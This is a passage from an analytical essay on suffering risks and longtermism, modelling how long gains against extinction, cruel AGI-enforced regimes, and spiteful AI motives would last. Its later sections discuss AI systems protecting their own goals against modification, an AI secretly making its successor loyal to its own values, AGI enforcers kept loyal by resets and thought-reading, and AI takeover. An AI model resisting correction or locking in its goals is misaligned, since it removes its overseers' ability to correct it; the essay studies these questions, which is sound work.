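So far the comparison has counted each century of existence as equally valuable. That can't be right in the three-state model, because a civilisation saved from extinction also gains and loses the safeguard over time. With a and b at 1% and h at 0.1%, a civilisation that starts with the safeguard can expect 524 centuries with it and 476 without it. Whether saving that civilisation is worth much depends on how bad the 476 centuries without it are.

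Tarsney raises a version of this worry about his own argument. In an earlier draft, quoted in MichaelA's (2021) forum post *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, he called it "Neutral Attractors", where an attractor is a persistent state. Perhaps a large interstellar civilisation would persist, but its healthy norms and institutions would not. If civilisations shift unpredictably between high-value and low-value states, the expected value of having one might be close to zero, however long it lasts. Our effects on the far future could then persist without mattering in expectation.

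MichaelA seems right to add that "low-value" must mean negative value here, since moving between slightly good and very good states would still give a positive average.

The later version of the paper no longer uses the label but raises the same concern. It allows that civilisations might cycle predictably between good and bad institutions, economic systems or moral norms, as well as change unpredictably. Persistence alone is not the aim, since, as Tarsney notes elsewhere in the paper, anyone can make a difference that lasts a million years by burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground.

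The table applies the worry to the three-state model. A century with the safeguard is worth 1, an empty century is worth 0, and the value of a century without the safeguard varies. The table assumes that each effort is certain to succeed, and it uses the same rates that gave a ratio of 21.

| Value of a century without the safeguard | Saving a civilisation that has the safeguard | Putting the safeguard in force |
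|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 762 | 24 |
| 0 | 524 | 48 |
| −0.5 | 286 | 71 |
| −1 | 48 | 95 |
| −2 | −429 | 143 |

If a century without the safeguard is still good, but less so, saving the civilisation is worth over thirty times as much as passing the ban. If it is as bad as a century with the safeguard is good, passing the ban is worth twice as much as saving the civilisation. On a scale where a century with the safeguard is worth 1, the two are equally valuable when a century without it is worth about −0.9. Below about −1.1, saving the civilisation does more harm than good in expectation.

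This reversal happens because laws are fragile. The civilisation can't keep its safeguards, so it spends nearly half of its long future without them, and the same lapse rate that shortened the ban's effect also reduces the value of survival. If we accept that nobody can predictably keep the future good, we should therefore be less enthusiastic about work to prevent extinction as well, unless we expect the bad periods to be mild or rare.

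Tarsney doubts that the value of survival is almost exactly zero, because the good and bad parts of the future would have to cancel nearly perfectly, which he thinks is improbable. The table supports this, since a modest change in the value of a bad century moves the result by hundreds of units. But his reply shows only that the value is unlikely to be close to zero, and the value could as easily be far below zero as far above it.

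Optimists can avoid this conclusion if good conditions tend to last longer than bad ones. MichaelA reads Toby Ord as more or less believing that they do. Suppose the lapse rate is 0.2% per century and the catch-up rate is 2%, so that a society is ten times as likely to adopt the ban as to drop it. The civilisation then spends about 913 of its 1,000 centuries with the safeguard. Even if a century without it is worth −1, saving the civilisation is worth 826 and passing the ban 87. Preventing extinction is valuable on this view because values tend to improve without our help, which also makes early campaigns for better values less necessary.

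### The argument about lock-in

In the forum discussion of April 2021, MichaelA took up Tarsney's view that the effects of reforms are less durable. MichaelA concluded that survival and extinction are much more obviously strong attractors than particularly good or bad ways of living, and placed a bit less weight than before on preventing the lock-in of a bad government or bad values.

Another commenter, jackmalde, had already asked whether lock-in isn't persistent by definition. He cited Greaves and MacAskill's argument that a world government might last indefinitely, because it would have no foreign enemies and advanced surveillance could prevent a revolution.

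In terms of the model, jackmalde is right. If the safeguard and its absence are both locked in, a and b are zero and the ratio is one, so the gain against suffering lasts as long as the gain against extinction. The choice between them then depends only on which century is worth more and which effort is more likely to succeed.

MichaelA accepted the definition but questioned how often it applies, since a state that looks like a lock-in might not be one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an apparently permanent safeguard really is permanent, and that its absence would be too. Otherwise, there is a 1% chance per century of losing the safeguard if it exists and a 1% chance of gaining it if it doesn't. If the extinction rate is 0.1% per century, the gain from the safeguard lasts 143 centuries on average, a seventh as long as the gain from averting extinction. The doubt justifies lowering the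 estimate but not ignoring the possibility of lock-in, since the 10% chance accounts for 100 of the 143 centuries.

MichaelA also pointed out that a reform can help prevent extinction. Such a reform, like Muñoz Morán's five-year law, can achieve its purpose before anybody repeals it. The lapse rate therefore matters for reforms whose benefits last only while people keep them in place, such as the ban on suffering minds.

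jackmalde's other complaint was that Tarsney implies institutional change is unlikely to be a true lock-in without giving much argument for it. The complaint seems fair. Tarsney introduces the point with the word "intuitively" and doesn't estimate how much faster the effects of reforms fade. The intuition comes from a history in which every ruler has died and no government has controlled the whole world.

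## Stopping a cruel regime from becoming permanent

Both of those facts could change. If a ruler who enjoyed other people's pain controlled the whole world and never died, the suffering itself would last. Stopping him from taking power would prevent harm for as long as his regime would have existed, provided no similar ruler arose later. This is the hardest case for the view that only gains against extinction are permanent.

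### Cruel people in power

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that malevolent rulers have already done enormous harm and could do permanent harm with better technology. They call people malevolent if they have very high levels of at least some of the traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (boldness without empathy or guilt) and sadism. Mild forms of these traits are common. Plenty of people enjoy seeing a political opponent embarrassed, for example, but very few would enjoy watching torture.

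Some of those few have ruled large countries. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Mao took pleasure in watching torture. After the 1944 plot against Hitler, executioners hanged the plotters with piano wire on his instructions, and a film crew recorded their deaths. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly.

Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence linking leaders' personalities to catastrophes is fairly weak. Historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain more than character. They still think character matters in autocracies, where a single person decides so much. They also note that Lee Kuan Yew and Mikhail Gorbachev used similar power relatively well.

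An indifferent dictator might run his economy on digital workers who suffer, but he would have no reason to refuse equally cheap workers who didn't. A sadist would refuse them because he wants the suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz relied on the hope that powerful people will rarely want the exact opposite of what we want, but that hope doesn't apply to a sadist. If he controlled the Earth and eventually other stars, nobody would be left to restrain him.

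### How a regime could stop changing

Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and other tyrannies have ended because their founders died of old age or their soldiers changed sides. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all of these causes. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that extremely stable regimes would be feasible, but say much less about whether anyone would build one.

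MacAskill retells their argument in his essay for Forethought. A government that dominates the world could write a constitution, as long and detailed as it likes, and train an AGI to understand and enforce it. It could then staff the army and the police with AI systems that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones. The working systems' goals might change as they learn about the world, so the regime would store copies of the original AGI in many places and regularly reload one to check them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what they meant.

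Storing the constitution is the easiest part. If each of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given point, a computer that takes a majority vote gets that point wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it errs about once in 100 million. These figures hold only if errors strike the copies independently, so the regime would have to keep them far enough apart that one earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

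Keeping the meaning of the regime's rules fixed is harder. A rule against rebellion doesn't settle every case that will come up in a changed world, and an AGI that learns enough to judge a new case may acquire new values. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest starting several fresh copies of the original AGI for each hard case, giving them the facts in different orders, and having them discuss their conclusions. If the copies couldn't agree, the regime could choose a safe option and prevent its systems from considering the question again. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress. Most people would hate to live in such a civilisation, but a tyrant might accept it.

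The main threats to the regime would then be outsiders and accidents. Most natural disasters that could threaten a whole civilisation would do so by filling the sky with dust for a few years, and machines that don't depend on sunlight could survive until it cleared. A regime with overwhelming economic power could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from arming themselves or leaving for another star. The remaining threats would be aliens and the eventual exhaustion of usable energy.

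Finnveden and colleagues are confident that a regime's values could be stored, but less sure that an AGI could be made to pursue them, because nobody yet knows how to give an AGI a chosen goal reliably. They think a dominant regime would need only a modest solution that works for human-level AI. Its system could be slow and expensive, because the regime could ban any better rival. Given AGI, they judge it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, since a regime that gave up growth and discovery would meet few surprises.

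### Immortal rulers and designed subjects

Such an AGI could also enforce the wishes of one person. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, his regime might never have ended.

Copies of Stalin might not have got along, though. Finnveden and his colleagues note that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could each pursue their own happiness and come into conflict. They expect newly designed AI systems to be easier to control than copies of human brains.

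Ending aging would, on its own, keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, according to an analysis by Anders Sandberg that Finnveden and his colleagues cite. But Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right, since most dictators may lose power long before they grow old, while the regimes that outlast their founders may change when the founders die.

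The economist Robin Hanson makes a more general objection in the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. Firms, cities and nations don't die of old age, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, yet people keep altering it and it tends to decay. Hanson can also easily imagine immortals competing with one another without ever producing a single ruler. So immortality would not by itself make a tyranny permanent, because the tyranny would still need a way to keep its values from changing and a way to shut out rivals.

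Designing the population could help with both. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and that people may become able to choose human children's preferences too. A dictator in such a world wouldn't need secret police, because he could design subjects who would never rebel. This would remove a common hope about bad regimes, that people who secretly hate them will one day bring them down. A ruler might also alter his own mind so that his views could never change.

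A tyrant who ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals, but one who ruled only part of it could also stay in power if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to expect this between stars, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances to hit precise targets, and defenders could surround themselves with protective dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. A sadist could then cause astronomical suffering by holding a few thousand star systems forever, without conquering everyone else.

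### From ten years in power to ten million

A ruler could arrange all this in stages. MacAskill describes a government whose leaders can at first secure power for only ten years. In that time they find ways to stay for another twenty, and during those twenty they find ways to stay for forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed at which a rocket no longer falls back to Earth.

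In an invented example, a regime's first period in power lasts ten years, each later period lasts twice as long as the one before, and the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power during each. They have a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of lasting twenty, about 10 million years. If their chance of losing power instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have an 81% chance of never losing it. The risk could plausibly fall for rulers who keep acquiring better surveillance and more obedient soldiers. But a long reign can also make rulers careless, and no past regime has lasted through many doublings.

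MacAskill concludes that the point of no return might come well before anyone can build an institution that lasts forever. If so, stopping an ordinary-looking coup shortly before AGI arrives could prevent a permanent tyranny, although it would be hard to tell at the time which coups would lead to one.

### What a later tyrant could undo

In the three-state model, a gain against suffering fades at the rate h + a + b. If the cruel regime would never end, b is zero, and the lapse rate, a, is the chance per century that a similar permanent regime arises in the world that escaped the first one. That world can repeal good laws, or live under a brutal government for fifty years, and still keep almost all the gain.

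Suppose the extinction rate is 0.1% per century, as before, and the chance of a similar regime is 5% per century for ten centuries and zero afterwards. The number of centuries of suffering averted is:

(1 − e^(−10(h + a))) / (h + a) + e^(−10(h + a)) / h

The first term covers the ten dangerous centuries and comes to about 8 centuries. The second covers everything after them and comes to about 600. The effect of preventing the regime therefore lasts about 608 centuries, or about 61% of the 1,000 centuries of existence that averting an extinction adds.

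That share is close to the chance that no similar regime arises during the ten centuries, which is also about 61%. A higher risk of extinction during those centuries would barely change the share. The next table gives the share for other levels and lengths of danger.

| Chance of a similar regime per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 10 centuries | 50 centuries | Danger never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
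| 1% | 99% | 91% | 62% | 9% |
| 5% | 95% | 61% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 82% | 14% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A person who thinks the danger will last one century can treat the two gains as about equally durable. If a danger of 5% per century never ends, the gain lasts about 20 centuries instead of 608. So the argument still has to assume that the danger of permanent cruelty will pass before another cruel regime takes hold, although this is a weaker assumption than the ban on suffering digital minds needed.

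If each century brings some chance that society settles into a stable state, then, as Finnveden and his colleagues observe, we should expect it to settle into one eventually. That state might be decent or cruel. If each has a 5% chance per century, the world will probably have settled within thirty centuries, and the benefit of preventing the first cruel regime lasts, on average, about half as long as the benefit of preventing extinction. If the decent outcome has a 9% chance per century and the cruel one 1%, it lasts about 90% as long. On this view, the gain depends much less on how many centuries the danger of a cruel regime lasts than on which state the world is likely to end up in.

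Settling other stars might also end the danger of a new tyrant taking over all of civilisation, because many groups would hold territory that nobody could capture. MacAskill thinks settlement could happen surprisingly soon after AGI, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way would need only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. But each settlement could still produce a tyrant of its own.

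The comparison with extinction could even reverse. A regime that can survive any natural disaster and stop others from building dangerous weapons should be harder to destroy than a free civilisation. If its extinction rate is 0.01% per century, against 0.1% for a free civilisation, then preventing the regime averts about 6,100 centuries of suffering in the ten-century example, six times as many centuries as averting an extinction adds.

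### Whether "permanent" would mean permanent

These results depend heavily on b being zero or very close to it. If the regime has a 1% chance of ending each century, preventing it averts only about 57 centuries of suffering in the ten-century example, and its share of extinction's duration falls from 61% to 6%. A tyranny that is very stable by historical standards can therefore still be temporary compared with extinction.

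History gives little support for anything close to zero. Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, acknowledges that earlier totalitarian regimes were temporary and localised, although he thinks a stable global dictatorship may become possible. MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux but compares it to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably and still ends with the ball in one slot. This proves little, because a roulette ball settles only when friction slows it, and a river has flowed for thousands of years without settling. He makes a better argument by listing the sources of change, such as death, invention, rebellion and foreign rivals, and explaining how technology might remove each one, though the list may be incomplete. Finnveden and his colleagues know of no convincing objection to the total stability of values, but concede that they can't rule out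 every possible source of drift.

The ruler might also change his mind. A regime can be stable against everything except its ruler's decisions, and over a million years he might grow bored or come to regret what he has done. MacAskill thinks a dictator is less likely than other people to reconsider his values, because nobody can force him to justify them or even to hear an opposing view.

Reasonable people should therefore be unsure about b. Someone who thinks the regime has a 20% chance of never ending, and otherwise a 1% chance of collapsing each century, should expect preventing it to avert about 167 centuries of suffering. That is a sixth of extinction's duration, and nearly three-quarters of the 167 centuries come from the 20% chance that the regime never ends.

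### How likely a cruel lock-in is

Many people would try to entrench themselves. MacAskill gives examples of such attempts going back to the Albigensian Crusade, which Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350. Well-meaning people also have a motive, because if they leave the future open, they risk fascists taking control of it. Rulers who could live indefinitely would benefit personally from a stable order, whatever they believed.

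*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, mainly because AGI could enforce a constitution or the stars could be divided among groups able to hold them. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of our uncertainty, measured as variance, about how well the future will go. He thinks most of that will come from something other than extinction or an AI takeover. He relies partly on a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, which in August 2025 put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 90%.

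These estimates cover every kind of lock-in, including permanent liberal democracy and a fair division of the galaxy. Only some lock-ins would involve astronomical suffering, and only some of those would involve a sadist. DiGiovanni says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Suppose lock-in and extinction are equally likely, and one lock-in in twenty is a cruel regime of the kind in the ten-century example. Counting both probability and duration, the danger from cruel regimes would be about 3% of the danger from extinction. The two would matter equally only if replacing a century of cruelty with a century of freedom did 33 times as much good as adding a century of freedom to an empty world. With the resources of a galaxy, a sadist might well cause harm on that scale.

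### Keeping cruel people out of power

Althaus and Baumann suggest developing tests for malevolence that people can't cheat. Psychologists mostly rely on interviews and questionnaires, and a clever sadist can lie in both. Colleagues and former friends might give better evidence, although he could have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might one day detect pleasure at the sight of someone else's pain, but that would require a lot of scientific progress. Psychologists know least about the most dangerous people, because researchers tend to study psychopaths in prison, while those with good self-control stay out of prison and may pass for selfless visionaries.

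Such tests could also do harm, since a government might falsely label its opponents psychopaths, and any imperfect test would condemn some innocent people. Althaus and Baumann think that reliable tests, with a strong norm of using them, would have significantly reduced the chances of Hitler, Mao and Stalin rising to power. That seems optimistic for anyone who takes power by force, since revolutionaries don't go through a formal selection process. Their political suggestions address this better. Revolutions and instability seem to help malevolent people rise, so stable democracies with checks on their leaders should make it harder, though many people already work on that.

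Like Muñoz Morán's five-year law, a test could work once and then disappear. A lasting test would also reduce the later danger. If it halved the 5% risk throughout the ten centuries, the share of extinction's duration would rise from 61% to 78%.

### Locking in the safeguards instead

The technology that could keep a tyrant in power could also enforce a good law. An AGI could permanently enforce a ban on creating digital minds that suffer, and the lapse rate that made the ban fragile would fall to almost nothing. Finnveden and his colleagues mention basic human rights as something we might want to protect this way. They add that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. In the table, a world that stays completely open keeps only 2% of extinction's duration at a 5% risk, because new tyrants can always try to take power.

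The obvious danger is locking in a mistake. If the people who wrote the ban believed that only programs resembling human brains could suffer, an AGI that faithfully enforced their intentions might permit the suffering of every other kind of mind forever. MacAskill has a related worry that moral progress may depend on new generations who don't simply share their parents' views, and that we might lose it if we design our successors and choose what they value. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) reproduces a passage from MacAskill's book in which he prefers open-minded values to narrow ones if lock-in is coming anyway, but thinks it better still to remove the risk of lock-in.

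It would be hard to ensure that no tyrant ever gains permanent power. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest a compromise, an institution that only a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, could change. It could forbid anyone from seizing permanent power and leave nearly everything else open. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends measures to gain time, such as requiring governments to renew treaties on digital rights at intervals or temporarily banning claims to territory in space.

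How long we should wait before making our safeguards permanent depends on how fast we learn. Suppose that doing it today would carry a 30% chance of a mistake as bad as the tyranny, and that each century of thought halves that chance. Suppose also that a tyrant has a 5% chance per century of taking over. The total chance of a permanent disaster is 30% if we act now, about 19% if we wait one century, 16.5% if we wait two, and 17.5% if we wait three. The numbers are made up, but the example suggests that both acting too soon and waiting forever could be serious mistakes.

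The methods that would keep an AGI enforcer loyal, such as resetting it, testing it in invented emergencies and reading its thoughts, might harm it. Finnveden and his colleagues warn that using these methods on human minds would be severely unethical, and that AI systems may also have interests that count morally. They think it may be possible to design systems that the methods wouldn't harm. If it isn't, a permanent institution set up to prevent suffering might cause a great deal of it.

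## An AI trained not to carry out cruel threats, and its successors

Some s-risk researchers hope to prevent astronomical suffering without a permanent institution, by shaping the motives of AI systems while people still control the training. The change would have to last only until some system can keep its own goals fixed.

Much of the suffering they have in mind would come from conflict. Suppose two AI systems built by rival groups are bargaining over a region of space. One represents people who care about digital minds, and the other threatens to create billions of suffering minds unless it gets the region. The second system may have no interest in suffering, but if its rival refuses, it may carry out the threat so that others believe its next threat. DiGiovanni compares this with the suffering that wars cause, and notes that a deal would have been better for everyone involved.

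### Less spite, or a harmless target

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines spite as an intrinsic desire, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want. By its own standards, a spiteful system loses less from a war that destroys both sides' resources, and gains more from victory because the loser ends up with less. It might also cause suffering simply because it values the harm. Reducing spite would make peaceful settlements more likely and weaken one motive for cruelty.

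Training could produce spite by accident. If developers make many agents compete and keep whichever scores highest relative to the rest, they reward agents for harming competitors. A system that learns by imitating people may pick up their vengefulness. And if agents learn to cooperate under the threat of a ruthless punishment, no agent ever has to carry it out, so training never corrects its severity. Macé and colleagues suggest judging agents by their absolute scores, replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and filtering vengeful examples out of the data. They still need a good test for spite, which would have to distinguish deterrence from revenge because we want agents to punish others sometimes.

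A surrogate goal instead changes what an extortionist threatens to do. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, who fears death and is therefore vulnerable to death threats. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Alice may still give him her money, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive. In the dispute over space, the first system would treat burning some resource as at least as bad as creating suffering minds, and its rival could threaten to burn the resource.

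For this to work, the sphere must be so rare that Alice's concern for it never distracts her, and the extortionist must believe the concern is real. He must also find the two threats about equally attractive. If threatening the sphere gets him less, he will go back to death threats, and if it gets him more, Alice will face more extortion than before. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that one side or the other usually won't know exactly how the two threats compare.

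Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran what they believe are the first experiments on the idea. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person represented by a language model. In one version of each scenario, the threat is an ordinary one, such as spending $100 on negative advertisements. In another, it is a surrogate threat to burn the same $100. They wanted the model to give in to both equally often. Instructing it to do so worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour, worked much better. So did a program that asked the model in separate steps whether the threat was a surrogate, which ordinary threat it corresponded to, and how to respond to that one.

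The program also had fewer side effects. When money might burn without anybody making a threat, fine-tuned models changed their behaviour by about 9%, and models inside the program by 1 to 5%. Because the program sits outside the model, an operator could also put a newer model into it and keep the surrogate goal without retraining. Oesterheld and colleagues used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5, and did not test whether a fine-tuned surrogate goal survives further training.

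### Until a system can protect its own goals

A ban on creating digital minds that suffer has to last as long as the economy it regulates, but a motive trained into an AI only has to pass from each generation of AI systems to the next until one can stabilise its own goals.

The reason to expect the bridge to end comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and DiGiovanni applies it to s-risks. An agent judges plans by the goals it has now. Suppose an AI's goal is to prove theorems, and it considers a modification that would make it care about poetry instead. It would then prove fewer theorems, so the modification is a bad plan by its present goal. The same reasoning applies to building a successor that cares about poetry. A system that can protect its goals will therefore tend to do so, whatever they are. This is why DiGiovanni thinks such an AI could begin a persistent state if it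 also outcompeted its rivals.

If that system is free of spite, its own goals will keep it that way without a parliament having to enforce it. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because they expect them to be "stickier" than the rest of an agent's behaviour.

The argument assumes that the system has its own definite goals, which may not be true of every capable AI. It also assumes that the system can control its successors' goals, which human developers can't yet do reliably. So the bridge may continue well past the first system that is smarter than humans.

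Surrogate goals fit the argument less well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who discussed a similar idea, objected that such a goal would not be stable. Once Alice cares about the sphere, a threat to make one is bad by her own standards, so she has a reason to adopt another surrogate goal or to stop caring about spheres. Baumann replies that she could also value keeping her modified goals, though he admits it isn't clear how to build in such a commitment.

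If the system replaced one harmless target with another, it would matter little to anyone else, as long as extortionists heard about the change. If it dropped the surrogate goal entirely, threats would again target whatever it originally valued. This might happen when the system first becomes able to rewrite itself, even if the surrogate goal had lasted until then.

### How much each generation costs

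Let q be the chance that the difference made by today's training survives when one generation of AI replaces another. If n replacements happen before some system stabilises its goals, the chance that the difference survives them all is q^n. For ten replacements, that chance is about 90% if q is 0.99, 35% if q is 0.9 and 0.1% if q is 0.5.

| Chance of surviving each replacement (q) | 3 replacements | 10 replacements | 20 replacements |
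|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The lapse rate and the catch-up rate both lower q, as they lowered the value of the ban, but here they apply per generation instead of per century. If a successor has an 8% chance of losing the trait, and a successor in a line without the trait has a 2% chance of acquiring it, q is 1 − 0.08 − 0.02, or 0.9.

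Unlike the ban's losses, these stop at the end of the bridge. If the system at the far end keeps its goals for as long as civilisation exists, and the extinction rate is 0.1% per century, a gain that gets across lasts 1,000 centuries on average. With a 35% chance of getting across, the gain is worth about 350 centuries, compared with 48 for the ban. If q is 0.5, the gain is worth about one century.

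Nobody knows q, and this uncertainty raises the chance of long-term survival, as it did with the other rates. If q is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.5, the chance of surviving ten replacements is 45%. Using the average q of 0.745 would give only 5%.

A trait's chance of lasting also depends on the number of replacements. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each one (q = 0.9), it has a 73% chance of surviving three, about twice its chance of surviving ten. We can't tell how many replacements remain, so we can't plan to wait until there are only a few, and people who discover that only three remain may have no method ready. Early research on spite may therefore do more good by giving later developers methods than by changing today's systems.

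The trait must also be in the first AI that stabilises its goals. If only one company trains its AI to have the trait, and that company has a 30% chance of building the first such AI, the 35% falls to about 10%. Persuading rival companies to adopt the method could matter as much as making the trait durable.

A trait that survives in a garbled form might be worse than none. DiGiovanni warns of a "near miss", in which training almost succeeds in making an AI care about suffering, but a small error makes it want more suffering. Most other errors in its goals would leave it indifferent to suffering. In a low-stakes case in 2019, OpenAI researchers tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce them. Surrogate goals might limit this particular risk. If an AI gave most weight to a surrogate goal such as preventing platinum spheres, reversing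 its goals would make it put most of its effort into producing the spheres.

### Whether trained dispositions survive more training

Two studies from 2026 bear on q, although neither measures it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one model, about 1% of the training text was synthetic articles, stories and papers in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then asked each model to choose between a good action and a bad one in 2,671 scenarios involving things like deception or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the synthetic documents. The improvement was about as large on 1,503 other questions that the documents had not covered.

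Both models then went through the same further training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When Tice and colleagues also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the other 9%.

So the gap shrank from 36 percentage points to 25. The ratio of the two gaps, about 0.7, isn't a direct estimate of q, though a q of 0.7 would leave less than 3% of the difference after ten generations. The instruction lowers bad behaviour by itself, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, and a smaller average gap is not the same as a chance that a trait disappears. The experiment also followed each model through one round of later training and did not build a successor.

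A third model, trained on extra documents about AI systems that behave badly, behaved better than the ordinary model after the later training. This result is awkward for anyone who hopes to set an AI's final motives early. Macé and colleagues think that if an AI's goals depend heavily on the course of its training, influencing them requires predicting which rough motives the training will produce and how those will settle into a final goal. They are not confident that reducing spite in a misaligned AI is possible.

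The other study tested whether trained traits survive later training meant to damage them. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 tests designed by others or already used at OpenAI. The researchers then trained the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, which in earlier research had made models misbehave far beyond medicine. It still scored higher than a baseline model on alignment tests, and its scores fell by less. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that further work must isolate the sources of this effect.

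Other work is less encouraging. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) studies compassion for animals added partway through a model's training, the trait closest to the one s-risk researchers want. Later training weakened this compassion, and how much depended on the subject of the later data. The paper also cites a finding that ten examples designed to do harm can be enough to compromise a model's safety training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research by Ji and colleagues in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining, the first and longest stage, was far more robust. If so, developers who want a trait to last should train it in early.

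All these experiments change a model and then train the same model again. A new generation may instead be trained from scratch, and then it can inherit its predecessor's dispositions only through the data and methods that developers carry over. To measure q, researchers would have to build two lines of models over several generations, the way companies do, train the trait into the first generation of only one line, and compare the two lines at each generation.

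This plan also conflicts with ordinary safety training. Tice and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI designing its successor can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. They count that as the bad choice, and most people worried about AI would agree. But an AI that leaves its successor's motives to its developers isn't protecting its goals, so it doesn't end the bridge. If developers succeed in keeping every system open to correction, people must choose the trait again in each generation, and its prospects look much like those of the ban. That may still be much safer than letting a system lock in its goals when nobody can verify what they are.

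### Extinction by AI has to get across too

The usual claim that preventing extinction takes a single act with lasting effects fits pandemics better than AI. A system trained today not to kill everyone is probably too weak to do so anyway, so the training helps only if it still influences the first successor that could. If that successor is ten generations away and each generation keeps the trait with probability q = 0.9, the trait has a 35% chance of lasting until then, the same as a trait that reduces spite.

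Surviving one dangerous system doesn't guarantee long-term survival either. Suppose each of ten generations has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Making the first one safe raises the chance that anyone is alive at the end from 34.9% to 38.7%, a gain of about 4 percentage points. If only the first generation were dangerous, the gain would be 10 points. People who expect a large benefit from preventing extinction by AI therefore have to assume that the danger stops, perhaps because a safe system protects its own goals and prevents anyone from building a dangerous one. The same event could end the period in which a spite-free system's training has to carry over to its successors.

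The two safeguards needn't have the same q. Developers don't want to die, so they have strong reasons to keep their systems from killing everyone, while few of them are thinking about spite. A safeguard against extinction is therefore less likely to lapse, but it is also more likely that someone else would have added it without our help. If the chances per generation are 2% for losing it and 8% for acquiring it anyway, q is 0.9, the same as in the spite example, where the two figures are reversed.

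Work on preventing extinction still has an advantage if the danger comes early. If a safe third-generation system spares people, they go on living even if the fourth generation loses the trait, as long as the fourth doesn't kill them. Reducing spite in the third generation, by contrast, achieves little for the far future unless that system or a later one gains lasting power while the reduction lasts. This comparison assumes an AI that would end civilisation altogether. If the AI would kill us and build a civilisation of its own, the case for stopping it already depends on human rule staying better than its rule for a very long time.

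## What the cases imply for the value of early work against suffering risks

The six cases don't divide neatly into lasting gains against extinction and fading gains against suffering. The table lists the conditions each case has to meet.

| Case | What must last | For how long | What would cancel the gain | What must be true of the future's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone | Civilisation of any kind | As long as possible | A later extinction, or another species or aliens taking our place | Better than an empty world, and better than our replacements' future |
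| Surviving one dangerous century | A low risk of extinction afterwards | As long as possible, though the precaution itself can end | Another dangerous period | Good on balance |
| Saving humanity so that it can decide later | The power and the will to change course | Until people know enough to choose and have acted | A permanent regime, indifference, or settlers who leave too early | Good on balance, or bad in ways that people would notice and stop |
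| Banning the creation of digital minds that suffer | The ban | As long as anyone could profit from such minds | Repeal, a similar ban that would have passed anyway, or extinction | Severe suffering makes it worse |
| Stopping a cruel regime from becoming permanent | Freedom from any similar regime | Until nobody can set one up | A similar regime, a collapse that would have ended the first one anyway, or extinction | Worse under the regime than without it |
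| Training an AI not to carry out cruel threats | The trained motive | Until an AI can protect its own goals | Retraining, a successor or rival without the motive, or developers who would have added it anyway | Severe suffering makes it worse |

Saving humanity so that it can choose its future later helps only if people keep the power and the will to change course, but the benefit of stopping a cruel regime doesn't depend on any particular law or belief surviving.

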